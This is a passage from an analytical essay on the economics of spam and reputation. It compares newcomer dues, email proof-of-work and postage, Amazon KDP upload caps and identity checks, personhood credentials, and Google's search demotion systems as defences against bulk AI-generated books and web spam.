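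Since nobody now gains by cheating and starting again, nearly all of the dues come from honest newcomers. Because names are free, the group earns 0.947 points per player per round instead of 1, a loss of about 5%.

Players could instead distrust newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated. This works until someone makes a mistake, which happens in almost every round when the group is large. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does appreciably better than dues when the group is large, mistakes are rare and fewer than 30% of players leave each round.

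An entry fee would replace the mistreatment of newcomers with a payment, but people value money differently. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a coin is worth a hundredth as much to rich players as to poor ones. If 10% of players leave each round, a fee must exceed 100 points to deter a rich cheat, but a poor player's whole stay is worth about 10 points.

Their preferred solution is an identifier that a person can get only once. A trusted intermediary checks who is applying, issues one identifier for each community and never reveals whose it is. A cryptographic technique can prevent the intermediary from learning which identifier it has signed. People can stay anonymous but cannot start again under a new name, so newcomers who use one of these identifiers don't have to accept worse treatment until they build a reputation.

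### How email charges dues, and how spammers avoid them

Singaraju and Kang met the same problem when they designed RepuScore, a system for sharing reputations between organizations. If a new domain starts with a high score, spammers can use up one domain after another. If it starts with a low score, honest new domains cannot get their mail accepted. They wanted senders to earn a good score over many periods. Their formula for a mail server is a moving average,

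new score = *w* × old score + (1 − *w*) × (good messages ÷ all messages)

where *w* is the weight on the past. With *w* at 0.9, a domain that starts at 0.1 and sends only good mail needs six periods to pass 0.5. With *w* at 0.5 it needs one.

Large email providers make new senders wait to earn trust. Google expects senders to increase their volume gradually, and it enforces its bulk-mail rules on new domains faster than it did on old ones. Word to the Wise, a consultancy, describes providers that limit how fast an unfamiliar sender can deliver mail while they decide whether it is a spammer. Others put some of the mail in the spam folder and watch whether recipients move it to the inbox. The consultancy also warns companies with a bad record that switching to a new domain won't help, because providers distrust new domains too.

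A shop with 100,000 subscribers that starts with 500 messages a day and doubles the number every three days can email its whole list in a single day after 24 days. An honest shop goes through this delay once, but a spammer whose domains become worthless soon after their first big mailing has to repeat it for each one. The delay therefore slows spammers more than honest newcomers, which is an advantage over the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, where everyone pays at the same rate.

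Spammers responded by sending from identities that already had good reputations. *SoK* (2018), a survey of email security, lists malware-infected computers among their methods, since mail from an ordinary person's machine arrives from an address with a clean history. Others used free webmail services, whose mail is authenticated and comes from a reputable domain. Taylor and colleagues describe spammers whose programs opened thousands of accounts. People solved the puzzles meant to keep programs out, sometimes for pay and sometimes without knowing they were helping spammers. No provider can refuse all mail from gmail.com, so the company that hosts the accounts has to judge these senders, but it often cannot see whether recipients at other providers reported the messages.

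Spammers still send from throwaway accounts at large providers. Levine (2025), in *SPF/DKIM/DMARC et.al*, reports getting business spam from such accounts, probably in batches of 1,000 or fewer because the providers cap what one account can send.

A score that changes slowly also protects a hijacker. Suppose a spammer takes over a domain with a RepuScore of 0.98, and 90% of its mail becomes spam. With *w* at 0.9, the score stays above 0.5 for seven periods. With *w* at 0.5, it stays above 0.5 for only one period, but a new spammer could also earn a good score almost at once. Singaraju and Kang wanted scores to rise slowly and fall quickly, which requires one weight for increases and another for decreases.

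### Name, account or bank details

Self-publishing meets all the conditions for Friedman and Resnick's problem. A pen name is free, and one account can publish under many names. Shoppers cannot see the account, so nothing in a listing connects a new name with an old one. Lawler complains in The American Scholar that Amazon treats the identity behind "Blake Whiting" as confidential, and asks what would stop the culprits from republishing the books under a new pseudonym.

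Everyone who opens an account with the shop benefits from its reputation, just as webmail users benefit from their provider's. The shop can attach a seller's record to any of three identities.

| Identity | How a seller escapes a bad record | Who can see the identity | Risk to honest sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's name | Chooses another name, at no cost | Everyone | An impostor spoils the real author's record |
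| Account | Opens or buys another account | The shop | One bad title counts against every pen name |
| Bank and tax details | Uses another person's or company's details | The shop | Couples, small presses and agencies share a record |

Of the three, a name is the least useful for punishing sellers, who can easily abandon a bad one, but the most useful for rewarding them, because a novelist who changes names loses loyal readers. The account suits most penalties because it covers all 21 of Coral Hart's pen names without revealing them to readers. Bank and tax details are most useful for recognizing a banned seller who opens another account, as Gmail recognizes a company behind several domains. A match should prompt a closer look, not an automatic ban. Criminals can also buy established accounts, so a long, clean record doesn't guarantee that a seller is honest.

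A shop could also act as the intermediary that Friedman and Resnick describe, keeping one hidden record for each person and letting them publish under any number of pen names.

First-time authors are the hardest case because, like spammers who have started again, they have a new account, an unknown name and no sales. Shops could make them wait, and the effect would depend on what they are selling. Several of the false biographies of Joseph Lelyveld were on sale the day he died, and with a two-week hold their sellers would have missed most of the interest in the news. A novelist who has spent two years on a book would barely notice the wait. But a hold would also have little effect on someone with hundreds of generated romances, which sell just as well a month later.

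Readers may put new authors at a greater disadvantage than any shop does. If readers can't tell a beginner from someone publishing generated books, it is safer for them to choose an author they already know, and the beginner has to sell cheaply or give books away to get noticed. Friedman and Resnick saw the same thing on eBay, where new sellers might have to accept lower prices. A flood of generated books makes this worse for honest beginners, even if every shop treats them well.

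### Buyers who don't complain

Friedman and Resnick assume that everyone learns of every act of cheating. Email comes close to meeting this assumption, because recipients can recognize unwanted mail in a second and report it with one click.

Readers learn much later, if at all, that a book is AI-generated, because they first have to buy or borrow it, read some of it and suspect something. Customers praised the Whiting books, so their opinions would have raised Whiting's reputation score. Other readers may know that a romance is AI-generated and enjoy it anyway, so they have nothing to report.

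Low sales weaken the signal further. Hart's novels sold fewer than 250 copies each on average, so a single complaint would put an average one over Gmail's limit of 0.3%. A shop could not act on one complaint, since any honest book can annoy one reader. Across all 50,000 copies, the same limit would be 150 complaints, which would be much harder to dismiss as chance. Shops should therefore add up complaints by account, although this wouldn't help with an impostor who has one title. They would also have to stop rivals from filing false reports. They could copy RepuScore's defence, which gives more weight to reports from participants with good records and ignores reports from participants with poor ones.

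People who didn't buy a deceptive book often have the best reason to complain about it. Lawler and Eric Cline recognized a problem that customers missed, so a shop that scores sellers should also count well-founded complaints from authors. Returned books and the number of pages subscribers read before giving up would add evidence without anyone having to complain, but they mainly identify dull books, and the Whiting histories apparently weren't dull. The shop could have noticed without any help from readers that Whiting was publishing implausibly fast, at 13 books in a week.

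## Upload limits, fees and identity checks

A shop could have slowed Whiting without judging any books, by limiting how many titles an account may publish in a week. This limit works only while accounts are hard to get, because a seller with ten accounts has ten times the allowance. Identity checks help keep accounts hard to get. A charge on every item doesn't have this weakness, since a seller pays the same total from ten accounts as from one. Engineers spent more than a decade trying to design such a charge for email.

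### Postage for email

In theory, a one-cent stamp would end most spam. If each sale earns $20, the sender would need one buyer in 2,000 messages to break even. In their 2004 paper *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton cite real spam campaigns with response rates of about one in 7,700 messages and about one in 43,000.

But honest senders would have to buy stamps too. In their slides for the same paper, Laurie and Clayton put the bill at $91 billion a year, which matches their estimate of 25 billion legitimate emails a day at a penny each. Somebody would also have to collect the money in every country and decide who keeps it. The nearest thing to real postage was Goodmail, which from 2006 charged businesses up to a cent a message for guaranteed delivery to AOL and Yahoo inboxes. It closed in 2011. Ordinary mail stayed free, so spammers could keep sending without paying.

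In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor had proposed that senders spend computing time on each message instead of paying money. A few seconds of an idle computer's time would barely affect an ordinary person, but a spammer would not have enough computing time to send millions of messages.

### How Hashcash works

Adam Back's Hashcash, from 1997, is the best-known system of this kind, called proof of work. Like signed files, it relies on a hash, which looks random and changes completely if one character of the text changes.

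Before sending an email, the sender's computer writes a line containing the recipient's address, the date and a number, then calculates the line's hash. It changes the number and tries again until the hash begins with, say, 20 zeros in binary. Each try has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of success, so this takes about a million tries on average. The recipient's server needs only one calculation to confirm the zeros. It also checks that the address and date are right and that it has not seen the line before, so a spammer cannot reuse one solution for every recipient. Requiring one more zero doubles the sender's average work without adding to the recipient's.

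Laurie and Clayton point out that a puzzle which took ten seconds on a fast PC of the time could take an hour or more on a Palm Pilot, a pocket computer. Researchers designed other puzzles that depend on memory speed, which varies much less between computers than processor speed. These took only about four times as long on the slowest machines as on the fastest.

### What price would stop a spammer?

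Ben Laurie, a security engineer, was considering a scheme that used a puzzle, so he and Richard Clayton of Cambridge University worked out how hard the puzzle should be for two types of spammer.

The first kind of spammer buys computers. Each costs about a dollar a day to own, power and connect, and the spammer wants a dollar a day in profit from each. Spammers had once charged advertisers as much as 0.1 cents an email, and Laurie and Clayton thought that price could return. At that price, a machine has to send 2,000 emails a day to bring in two dollars. A day has 86,400 seconds, so a puzzle that takes just over 43 seconds per email keeps the machine below 2,000.

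The second spammer hijacks other people's computers with a virus and pays nothing. Laurie and Clayton assumed a million such machines, each of which would have to send 47,000 emails a day to match the volume of spam in June 2004. To reduce spam to 1% of legitimate mail, the puzzle would have to take 346 seconds per email, which would limit each machine to 250 emails a day. The owners might never notice, because the virus could solve puzzles while the computer was otherwise idle.

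Laurie and Clayton then compared both limits with the mail that about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider sent. The average non-spamming machine sent about 60 emails a day, not counting mailing lists.

| | Spammer buys machines | Spammer hijacks a million machines |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per machine | 2,000 a day | 250 a day |
| Work per email | 43 seconds | 346 seconds |
| Limit compared with the honest average | 8 times, after allowing for slower computers | 4 times |
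| Honest customers above the daily limit | 0.62% | 1.56% |
| Honest customers above the limit in an active hour | 5% | 13% |

The hourly figures are much worse because a spammer's machines run all night, while many people in 2004 switched on a computer, wrote their mail and switched it off. Exceeding the limit would often delay mail rather than block it. Someone with 20 emails to send at 346 seconds each would wait almost two hours for the last to leave. Laurie and Clayton also made things easier for the scheme by exempting mailing lists from the work.

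The least certain figure is the million hijacked machines, which was an informed guess. With 100,000 hijacked machines, the limit could rise to 2,500 emails a day and the puzzle would take 35 seconds. With ten million, the limit would be 25 a day, less than the average honest person sent. Anyone setting the puzzle's difficulty would therefore have to know how many computers criminals control, and make the puzzle harder for everyone whenever a new virus spread.

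### Replies, and a revival against crawlers

Adam Back objected that senders need not do proof-of-work for every message. Under the CAMRAM design, they would do it only when writing to someone for the first time. *Proof-of-work analysis* (Laurie, 2004) answers that this might well change the calculations but would add many complications. In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen proposed requiring work only for messages that a filter flags as suspicious.

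*The Economics of Proof-of-Work* (Liu, 2007) gives the most developed reply, which is to make the puzzle's difficulty depend on the sender's reputation. Unknown senders solve a hard puzzle for their first few emails and an easy one after that. If a sender is caught sending spam even once, the hard puzzle returns for a set period. Liu had reason to be strict with unknown senders, because the security company CipherTrust had found that more than 95% of mail from previously unseen addresses was malicious. Liu calculated that the system would still work if spammers' costs were ten or twenty times lower than everyone else's.

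However, a provider that can tell which senders deserve the hard puzzle can also refuse or delay their mail, and large providers chose to do so. The puzzle helps only in the minutes before the provider notices the spam. An article on CircleID, a site about internet infrastructure, reports that Dwork agreed that hijacked machines made the idea unusable. According to *Will Proof-of-Work Die a Green Death?* (2009) on Shostack + Friends Blog, no full refutation of Laurie and Clayton had appeared five years later, and critics were by then also objecting to the wasted electricity.

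Proof of work came back in 2025 as a defence for websites. Companies training AI models were using programs called crawlers, which copied pages so often that small sites became slow or went down. Xe Iaso, a software developer, released Anubis, which makes a visitor's browser solve a Hashcash-style puzzle before the page loads. Several large free-software projects adopted it.

Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher, calculated how little computing a crawler needs to get past Anubis. At the default setting a puzzle takes about 65,000 tries, and the pass lasts a week. A free cloud server making two million tries a second could get passes for more than 11,000 sites in about six minutes. In August 2025 Codeberg, a site that hosts software projects, reported that AI crawlers had learned to solve the puzzles. Anubis still stops crawlers that cannot run the puzzle's code, but the computation itself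 deters hardly anyone, so Anubis works mainly as a test of whether the visitor has something like a full browser.

The same approach would be impractical for books. Suppose a generated novel costs $2 to make, and a shop wants to double that by making authors spend another $2 on electricity. The PC that Laurie and Clayton describe uses 120 watts, at 8.5 cents a kilowatt-hour, so every author would have to run it for about eight days per book.

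### A fee for each book

Fees suit bookshops better than email, because a shop already exchanges payments with its publishers and most authors publish rarely. Breed (2026), in *Publishing on KDP, step by step*, calculates that a $4.99 novel earns its author roughly $3.49 a sale, less a few cents for delivery. If KDP charged $25 for each new title, eight sales would cover the fee. The bulk publisher with 456 titles and 37 ratings would have owed $11,400. For Hart's novels, which may have earned somewhat under $450 each, the fee would have taken about 6% of the income.

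A fee would thus remove the books that sell almost nothing and leave the profitable ones, whether a person or a machine wrote them. That would clear a lot of junk from search results, but it wouldn't do much about dilution, which comes from generated books that people buy. It would also remove honest books that sell fewer than eight copies, such as family histories and local guides. The fee would be hardest on the poorest writers, which is Friedman and Resnick's objection to entry fees in general.

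The fee could be smaller if the shop spent it on checking uploads. A $5 fee would pay a reviewer earning $30 an hour to spend ten minutes on each new title. No shop with free uploads can afford that at 300,000 titles a month.

The music business shows why the charge has to be on each item. Most independent musicians reach streaming services through a distributor, and several distributors charge a flat yearly fee for unlimited uploads. At DistroKid, one of the largest, the fee has been about $25, so someone who uploads 1,000 tracks a year pays 2.5 cents per track. The French streaming service Deezer, using its own detector, counted about 10,000 fully generated tracks a day in January 2025, a tenth of everything it received. A year later it counted about 60,000 a day, or 39%. These figures imply that other uploads rose only from about 90,000 to 94,000 a day. Deezer's detector may miss some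 generated music, but flat fees did not prevent a sixfold increase in the number of generated tracks it detected.

In February 2023 Neil Clarke, editor of the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld, closed submissions after receiving about 500 machine-written stories and 700 genuine ones in under three weeks. He ruled out a submission fee because it would shut out too many legitimate authors. This is a bigger concern for a magazine than for a shop, because the magazine buys only a handful of stories each month and nearly everyone who paid the fee would get nothing back.

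### Amazon's caps

Amazon limits uploads instead of charging for them. In September 2023 it announced that it was lowering the number of new titles a publisher could create, though it said it had "not seen a spike" in publishing. Gizmodo reported that Amazon already had a higher limit, which it would not disclose. The announcement did not state the new limit, but Amazon confirmed to the Authors Guild (2023) that it was three titles a day.

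*Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit* (Holloway, 2026) dates the next limit, ten titles a week, to 2025. The current limit took effect on 21 September 2026 and allows two new titles a week in each format, so an author can release two books as e-books, paperbacks and hardbacks in the same week. Amazon announced it in its forum for publishers. In February 2026, Amazon's help page *What file formats are supported for eBook manuscripts?* mentioned a limit at the bottom but didn't give the number.

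The table shows what each cap allows one account. The last column uses the example of Jill Sanders, a novelist who earns 80% of her revenue from her 114 older books, according to *How One Author Profits from a 114-Book Backlist* (Yee, 2026).

| Cap | E-books in a year | Time to upload 114 e-books |
|---|---|---|
| 3 a day (2023) | 1,095 | 38 days |
| 10 a week (2025) | 520 | 12 weeks |
| 2 a week in each format (2026) | 104 | 57 weeks |

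The 2023 cap must have affected very few people. The monthly number of new e-books on Amazon roughly tripled in the years around it, and Hart's 200 novels a year would have used less than a fifth of one account's allowance. The 2026 cap is the first to interfere with bulk publishing. A seller who wants to publish 1,000 new e-books a year now needs ten accounts, and one with Hart's output needs two. Even Bill Johns, who publishes about ten titles a month under his own name, slightly exceeds the limit.

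Whether this cap shrinks the flood depends on how many accounts the books come from. At 104 e-books a year each, about 35,000 accounts could publish 300,000 titles a month. If most generated books come from people who upload one or two a month, the cap will hardly matter. Amazon knows how uploads are distributed across accounts but has not published the figures, and the market studies of generated books stop before September 2026.

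The limit certainly affects authors moving a backlist to Amazon, perhaps because a publisher has returned their rights. Someone with Sanders's catalogue would wait more than a year to put the last book on sale, and would lose the income from it in the meantime. A small press publishing 30 authors from one account has the same allowance as a single author. Amazon offered exceptions in 2023, and its help page invited publishers who regularly create many titles to ask for one. Such requests look easy to approve when the books have been on sale elsewhere for years, because Amazon can check their publication dates, but new presses have no such evidence.

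### What another account costs

Amazon forbids a second account, even under another email address, so a seller who needs ten has to break its rules. It also requires valid tax details before anyone can publish. Other platforms had similar rules, and a trade in ready-made accounts developed in response.

The best measurement of that trade comes from *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013). The researchers bought about 120,000 Twitter accounts from 27 sellers over ten months, for 1 to 20 cents each, with a median of 4 cents. The sellers opened accounts from thousands of hijacked computers, so that no single IP address was used for suspiciously many sign-ups, and paid people to solve the sign-up puzzles. From the purchased accounts, the researchers found patterns in names and sign-up timing that identified the sellers' accounts. They used these patterns to find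 several million more accounts from the same sellers in Twitter's records, and Twitter disabled 95% of them.

The market collapsed briefly after the purge. Of the accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards, 90% no longer worked, but two weeks later that share had fallen to 54%. The sellers had adjusted their methods, so a platform that wanted lasting results would have had to repeat the purchases and the purge indefinitely.

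Nobody seems to have measured the price of KDP accounts, which must be higher because each needs tax details and somewhere to send royalties. But a price alone doesn't settle whether caps work. If an account costs *A* and lasts *k* weeks before the shop closes it, a cap of two titles a week adds

*A* ÷ 2*k*

to the cost of each e-book. A $200 account that lasts a year adds less than $2, which a seller could ignore. One that lasts five weeks adds $20. Under the cap of three a day, the seller could have put 105 titles through the same account in those five weeks, at less than $2 each. Tight caps therefore make it more expensive to lose an account, but only if the shop finds the offending accounts quickly.

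### What Amazon's identity check proves

Amazon first asked some publishers for photographs of a government document, Jane Friedman reported when the identity checks started. In November 2025 it required all existing accounts to pass the check, according to Luminare Press (2025), a company that helps authors publish. The Blog Herald's *Self-publishing produced roughly one hundred thousand ebooks a month before ChatGPT* (2026) found no confirmation of a popular claim that reaching a certain number of titles automatically triggers the check.

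The publisher must photograph a physical ID, because Amazon doesn't accept printouts or digital IDs. The name and country on it must match the account. Amazon may also ask for a selfie and record the session while the publisher photographs the ID, to catch people who hold up a picture or replay a video. The result usually arrives in about 30 seconds. Amazon can repeat the check later, and anyone who runs out of attempts can't try again.

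Passing an identity check shows that somebody had a plausible document in the right name on that day, but not that the same person runs the account, wrote the books or has any right to the author's name on the cover. The people who impersonated Jane Friedman could have passed with their own passports. The check does make accounts harder to get, since a seller with 1,000 titles a year must now find nine other people or their documents.

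A seller can pay relatives or strangers to pass the check with their own genuine documents and hand over the account. Forgery has also become cheap. In 2024 the news site 404 Media paid $15 for a convincing picture of a fake driving licence on a carpet, from a service that claimed to make them with AI, and used it to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. Amazon's selfie and recorded session make that trick harder, but a fraudster has to succeed only once per account.

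Identity checks reject some honest people. *Authors, we're almost at 100 signatures* (K W, 2026), a petition update, describes authors with valid documents whom Amazon's check rejected and locked out of their accounts. A hundred signatures are very little evidence of how often this happens, and Amazon publishes no error rate. Clarke rejected commercial identity services for Clarkesworld partly because they cover some parts of the world so badly that using them would effectively ban whole countries.

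Identity checks burden writers who need anonymity more than they burden people who are willing to publish junk under their real names. Anonymous writers can still use pen names or publish through a company, but Amazon knows their legal names and requires a physical address, not a post office box. A teacher who writes erotica, or a woman hiding from a violent former husband, has to trust that no employee, court or hacker will ever connect the pen name to the legal name. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that intruders had reached about 70,000 users' identity photographs through a contractor.

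### One credential per person

To enforce an upload cap, a shop needs to know that two accounts belong to different people, but not who those people are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that each applicant is a real person who has not applied before, then gives them a single credential. The holder uses cryptography to prove to a website that they have a valid credential without showing which one.

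The website sees a code that stays the same whenever that person returns, so it can count uploads and enforce bans. Another website sees a different code for the same person, so the two sites can't match their records. The issuer can't see where anyone uses the credential. This is close to the once-only identifier that Friedman and Resnick recommended, and it would suit pen names well. One person could publish under 21 names that share one weekly allowance, and the shop would never learn the person's legal name through the check. Amazon would still need the legal name for tax, so privacy would improve much more on sites that don't pay contributors.

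The credential doesn't show who wrote a text, so a person who holds one can still upload generated books, up to the cap. If a shop accepts several issuers, a person may also be able to get a credential from each. If the credential did reliably limit each person to one account, a mistaken ban would be permanent, because the person could not open another. *Why Amazon is Terminating Innocent Authors* (Umstattd, 2026) describes how innocent authors whom Amazon has shut out already lose every book and may lose the royalties it owes them.

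People can also sell or rent out their credentials. World, formerly Worldcoin, is a project that scans people's irises to give each of them one digital identity. In 2023, sellers in China reportedly offered its verified accounts for around $30. At that price, a rented credential used to publish 104 e-books would add 29 cents to the cost of each. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials expire and asking holders to prove again that they are the rightful owner, which would force a seller to keep paying the person behind each one.

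That would raise the rent, but probably not by much at a bookshop. Most people will never publish a book, so they would lose little if they rented out their credential and were banned from publishing at one shop. Because the codes differ from site to site, the ban would not follow them anywhere else.

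## Demotion in search results

A seller who rents a credential and gets a junk book into the shop still needs shoppers to see it. Search engines have worked on making junk harder to find for more than two decades, because they can't stop anyone from publishing a web page and can only decide where to list it.

### Why search engines demote pages

In February 2011 The New York Times asked Google why the department store J.C. Penney ranked first for so many ordinary searches. The newspaper had found links to the store on some 2,000 pages, many of them on unrelated sites. On the evening Google acted, Penney's result for "Samsonite carry on luggage" fell from first place to 71st in about two hours, without Google having to delete anything.

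Search engines already rank pages, so an engine that is only 70% sure a page is spam can move it down a little, then further as evidence builds up, whereas deletion is all or nothing. People can often still find a wrongly demoted page by searching for its name. Spammers also learn less from demotion, because a page can fall in the results for many reasons unrelated to spam, while the owner of a deleted page knows it was detected.

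Google reports in *Why keeping spam out of Search is so important* that it finds more than 25 billion spammy pages a day and ranks most of them too low to matter. It removes some pages altogether, especially harmful ones such as hacked pages that distribute malware. When a human reviewer penalizes a site (a "manual action"), Google notifies the owner, who can ask for reconsideration. When an automated system demotes a page, the owner usually has to infer this from falling traffic.

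Demotion can be a harsh penalty, since hardly anyone scrolls to the 71st result. But it has little effect when there are few pages to rank above the bad one. If only eight pages match a search, the worst of them can't rank lower than eighth.

### How a link farm beats a ranking signal

Google's PageRank gave more weight to links from pages that had many incoming links themselves. Scaled so that a page without incoming links scores 1, the formula is

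score = 1 + 0.85 × Σ (linking page's score ÷ number of links on that page)

The 0.85 is the probability that an imaginary reader follows a link instead of jumping to a random page. If every page links somewhere, the average score is about 6.7.

Suppose a florist has a good website, and 50 average pages link to it. Each of those pages has ten links, so it passes on a tenth of its score, or about 0.67, through each link. The florist's page scores 1 + 0.85 × 50 × 0.67, or about 29.

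A rival creates 100 worthless pages. Each links only to the rival's shop, and the shop links back to all of them. If *T* is the shop's score and *F* the score of each worthless page, then

*T* = 1 + 0.85 × 100 × *F*

*F* = 1 + 0.85 × *T* ÷ 100

The solution is *F* = 3.6 and *T* = 310. The shop's score is more than ten times the florist's, although nobody outside the farm has linked to the shop. A farm of 1,000 pages would raise the shop's score above 3,000.

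PageRank worked well at first because people made links for reasons unrelated to search rankings. Once links could bring in customers, people began making them to influence the rankings, and a link became much weaker evidence that anyone liked the page.

In 2004 researchers at Stanford and Yahoo proposed TrustRank, in which only pages that people have vetted get the starting point of 1 and every other page gets 0. The farm's two equations then have only one solution, in which both scores are zero. However, a new, honest florist's page also scores zero until a chain of links leads to it from a vetted page. Outsiders don't know how much of this idea Google uses.

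As in email, spammers can get around such a system by using someone else's good reputation. They can buy links from respected sites, buy a lapsed domain that still has a good record, or rent a section of a newspaper's website. Google eventually wrote a rule against each of these.

### Panda and Penguin

By 2010 the bigger nuisance was content farms, companies that paid writers small sums for huge numbers of articles matching popular searches. Google responded by launching Panda in February 2011. Google engineers told Wired that they had asked outside testers questions such as whether they would trust a site with their credit card, then looked for signals that would reproduce the testers' judgements.

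Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) reported that Panda noticeably changed 11.8% of searches. Panda also demoted 84% of the several dozen domains that users of a browser extension had blocked most, although it had not used their block data. This is good evidence that Panda caught sites people disliked, but it doesn't show how often Panda was wrong, because Google gave no figure for demoted sites that users liked.

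Many people had expected Panda to hit eHow, a large content farm, but Search Engine Land's *Number Crunchers* reported two studies in which eHow had gained. That April, Google extended Panda to all English-language searches and began using data on which sites users had blocked, according to Google (2011). This may have improved the ranking, but Google could no longer use the data as an independent check on it, and spammers now had a reason to block their rivals.

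After the April change, SISTRIX, a company that sells search-ranking data, compared results for a million search terms. Its visibility index, which weights a site's positions by the clicks they usually attract, fell by 84% for ehow.co.uk. The site had lost most of its audience but still appeared for 139,687 of its previous 381,271 search terms, more than a third.

Penguin followed in April 2012 and targeted manipulative links and pages stuffed with search terms. Google (2012) gave the example of a page whose links were unrelated to the surrounding text. Software had "spun" that text into near-gibberish to avoid repeating its source. A language model can now reword a source in fluent prose. Google estimated that Penguin visibly affected 3.1% of English searches and 5% of Polish searches, where spam was more common. It refused to name the signals Penguin used in case spammers exploited them.

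Google updated Penguin only occasionally, so sites that had cleaned up their links after one update sometimes waited almost two years for the next. Site owners also feared sabotage, because a competitor could buy bad links to their pages. Google let owners list links it should disregard, then changed Penguin in 2016 to ignore bad links instead of demoting the whole site. A shop that finds suspicious purchases of a book could likewise leave them out of the sales rank without penalizing the book, since a rival may have made them.

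### SpamBrain and the helpful-content system

Google began using SpamBrain, a machine-learning system, in 2018. It learns from known spam and looks for similar pages and sites, including sites that buy or sell links. Google said that SpamBrain found almost six times as many spam sites in 2021 as in 2020, and five times as many in 2022 as in 2021. That is an almost thirtyfold increase in two years, but it could reflect better detection, more spam, or both. Google doesn't publish SpamBrain's error rate.

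In August 2022 Google introduced the helpful-content system, designed to identify pages made mainly to attract search traffic. It rated sites as a whole, so a large number of unhelpful articles could lower the rankings of good ones on the same site. That made sense against publishers who surrounded a few good pages with thousands of poor ones, but a mistake could make a small publisher lose traffic to every article at once.

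Google merged this system into its main ranking in March 2024. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) explained that Google no longer used a single signal or system to judge helpfulness. This probably made the ranking harder to manipulate, but site owners could no longer identify one score that had harmed them.

### The 2024 rule against mass production

Google's older rule covered pages that software generated to manipulate rankings. By 2024 it was often hard to tell whether software had written a page. The Decoder's *Google targets AI spam and low quality content* describes TS2 Space, a Polish satellite-internet provider that had published more than 300,000 AI-written blog articles since February 2023 and had received millions of hits within months.

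Google's new rule prohibits scaled content abuse, which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users, "no matter how it's created". It therefore covers a thousand worthless pages written by freelancers as well as a thousand generated by a language model. Google doesn't have to determine who or what wrote the pages, but it still has to infer the publisher's purpose, presumably from the number of pages and how little each one offers.

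Google's *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search* (2024) first predicted that the March changes, together with work since 2022, would cut low-quality, unoriginal content in results by 40%. In April Google raised the figure to 45%. It did not say how much of this content there was to begin with. If it had made up 10% of results, a 45% cut would leave about 5.5%. Google also decided what counted as unoriginal, so nobody else could repeat the measurement.

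Ian Nuttall, who builds websites, checked 49,345 sites that March and found that 837 had disappeared from Google's index. He estimated that those sites had been getting more than 20 million search visits a month, or about 25,000 each. Google therefore does remove sites when it is sure enough that they are spam.

Spam updates, in which Google improves its automated systems and reorders the results, have since become frequent. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google December 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* that the 8 December update was the fifth of the year. Google refused to tell him what share of searches the update affected, although it had volunteered that figure for Panda and Penguin.

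### What outsiders measured

Search quality is hard to study because results change constantly and people want different things from a search. A 2024 study by Janek Bevendorff and colleagues focused on product reviews, which attract spammers because reviewers earn commission when readers click through to a shop. It tracked the results of 7,392 searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Pages that earn commission were a small minority of all the reviews in the study's comparison collection but a majority of those that ranked well, and higher-ranked pages tended to have simpler, more repetitive text. Google's updates improved the results, but mostly for a short time. Google replied that product reviews don't represent search as a whole, which is true, though they may be a good guide to searches where money is at stake.

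Several companies have measured how much AI-generated text ranks in search results. Originality.ai, which sells an AI-text detector, tracks the first 20 results for 500 search terms. Graphite, a search-marketing agency, classified articles that Google ranked. Ahrefs, which sells search data, examined 600,000 pages from the top 20 results for 100,000 search terms. Their 2025 figures look incompatible because each company counted something different.

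| Measured by | What it counted | Share of ranking pages |
|---|---|---|
| Ahrefs | Pages entirely generated | 4.6% |
| Graphite | Articles mostly generated | 14% |
| Originality.ai | Pages its detector classed as generated | 17% to 20% |
| Ahrefs | Pages with any generated text | 86.5% |

Graphite also estimated that about half of newly published English-language articles were mostly generated. The contrast between 50% and 14% suggests that generated articles have trouble ranking. But many high-ranking pages predate ChatGPT, so the comparison overstates the difference. New sites of any kind also have fewer links.

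Ahrefs found practically no relationship between the share of generated text on a page and its position within the top 20. This fits Google's claim that it doesn't demote pages for being generated. The same result would be expected if most ranking pages are human work edited with AI, which is the hardest kind of text for a detector to classify.

### Sites that lost their traffic

HouseFresh, a small site that tests air purifiers, reported in May 2024 that it had lost 91% of its search traffic. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Charleston Crafted, a home-improvement site run by a couple, had lost more than 70%. Many other independent publishers said their losses began with the helpful-content update of September 2023 or the changes of March 2024.

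Few demoted sites recovered fully. Glenn Gabe, a search consultant, tracked nearly 400 sites that had fallen sharply in September 2023. After a broad ranking update in August 2024, about a fifth of them had gained 20% or more in visibility. A site that had lost 80% of its visibility and then gained 20% would be at 24% of its old level.

In October 2024 Google invited about 20 affected publishers to its headquarters. Several wrote afterwards that Google's staff had apologized and found nothing wrong with their sites, but could not promise that the traffic would return. Google has said publicly that its changes help searchers and that some sites lose out whenever results are reordered. In a March 2024 post, it told publishers of satisfying content that they had nothing special to do. This was little help to publishers who thought they already made such content but had still lost readers.

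The losses are well documented, since owners can count their visitors and outside firms can see when a page falls in the results. When a site's rankings collapse within days of an update, the update is very probably responsible, but the timing doesn't show why Google's systems ranked other pages higher. Owners who blame a bias towards big brands, or say Google mistook their writing for AI output, are guessing.

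Overlapping changes make the guessing harder. Google finished a broad ranking update on 24 November 2026 (Schwartz, 2026, *Google November 2026 Broad Core Update Is Done Rolling Out*) and started its December spam update two weeks later. Google also began placing AI-written answers above the results in 2024. The Pew Research Center found that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches that showed such an answer, compared with 15% of those that did not. People ask different things in the two kinds of search, so the AI answers may not explain the whole difference, but a site could lose many visitors without dropping in the rankings.

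Even trade journalists who generally support the updates expect errors. Search Engine Land (2026) wrote of the June spam update that some sites will always get hit without spamming. Schwartz adds that recovery can take many months. A large newspaper can live on subscription revenue in the meantime, but a couple whose site depends on search traffic may have to close it.

### The European inquiry

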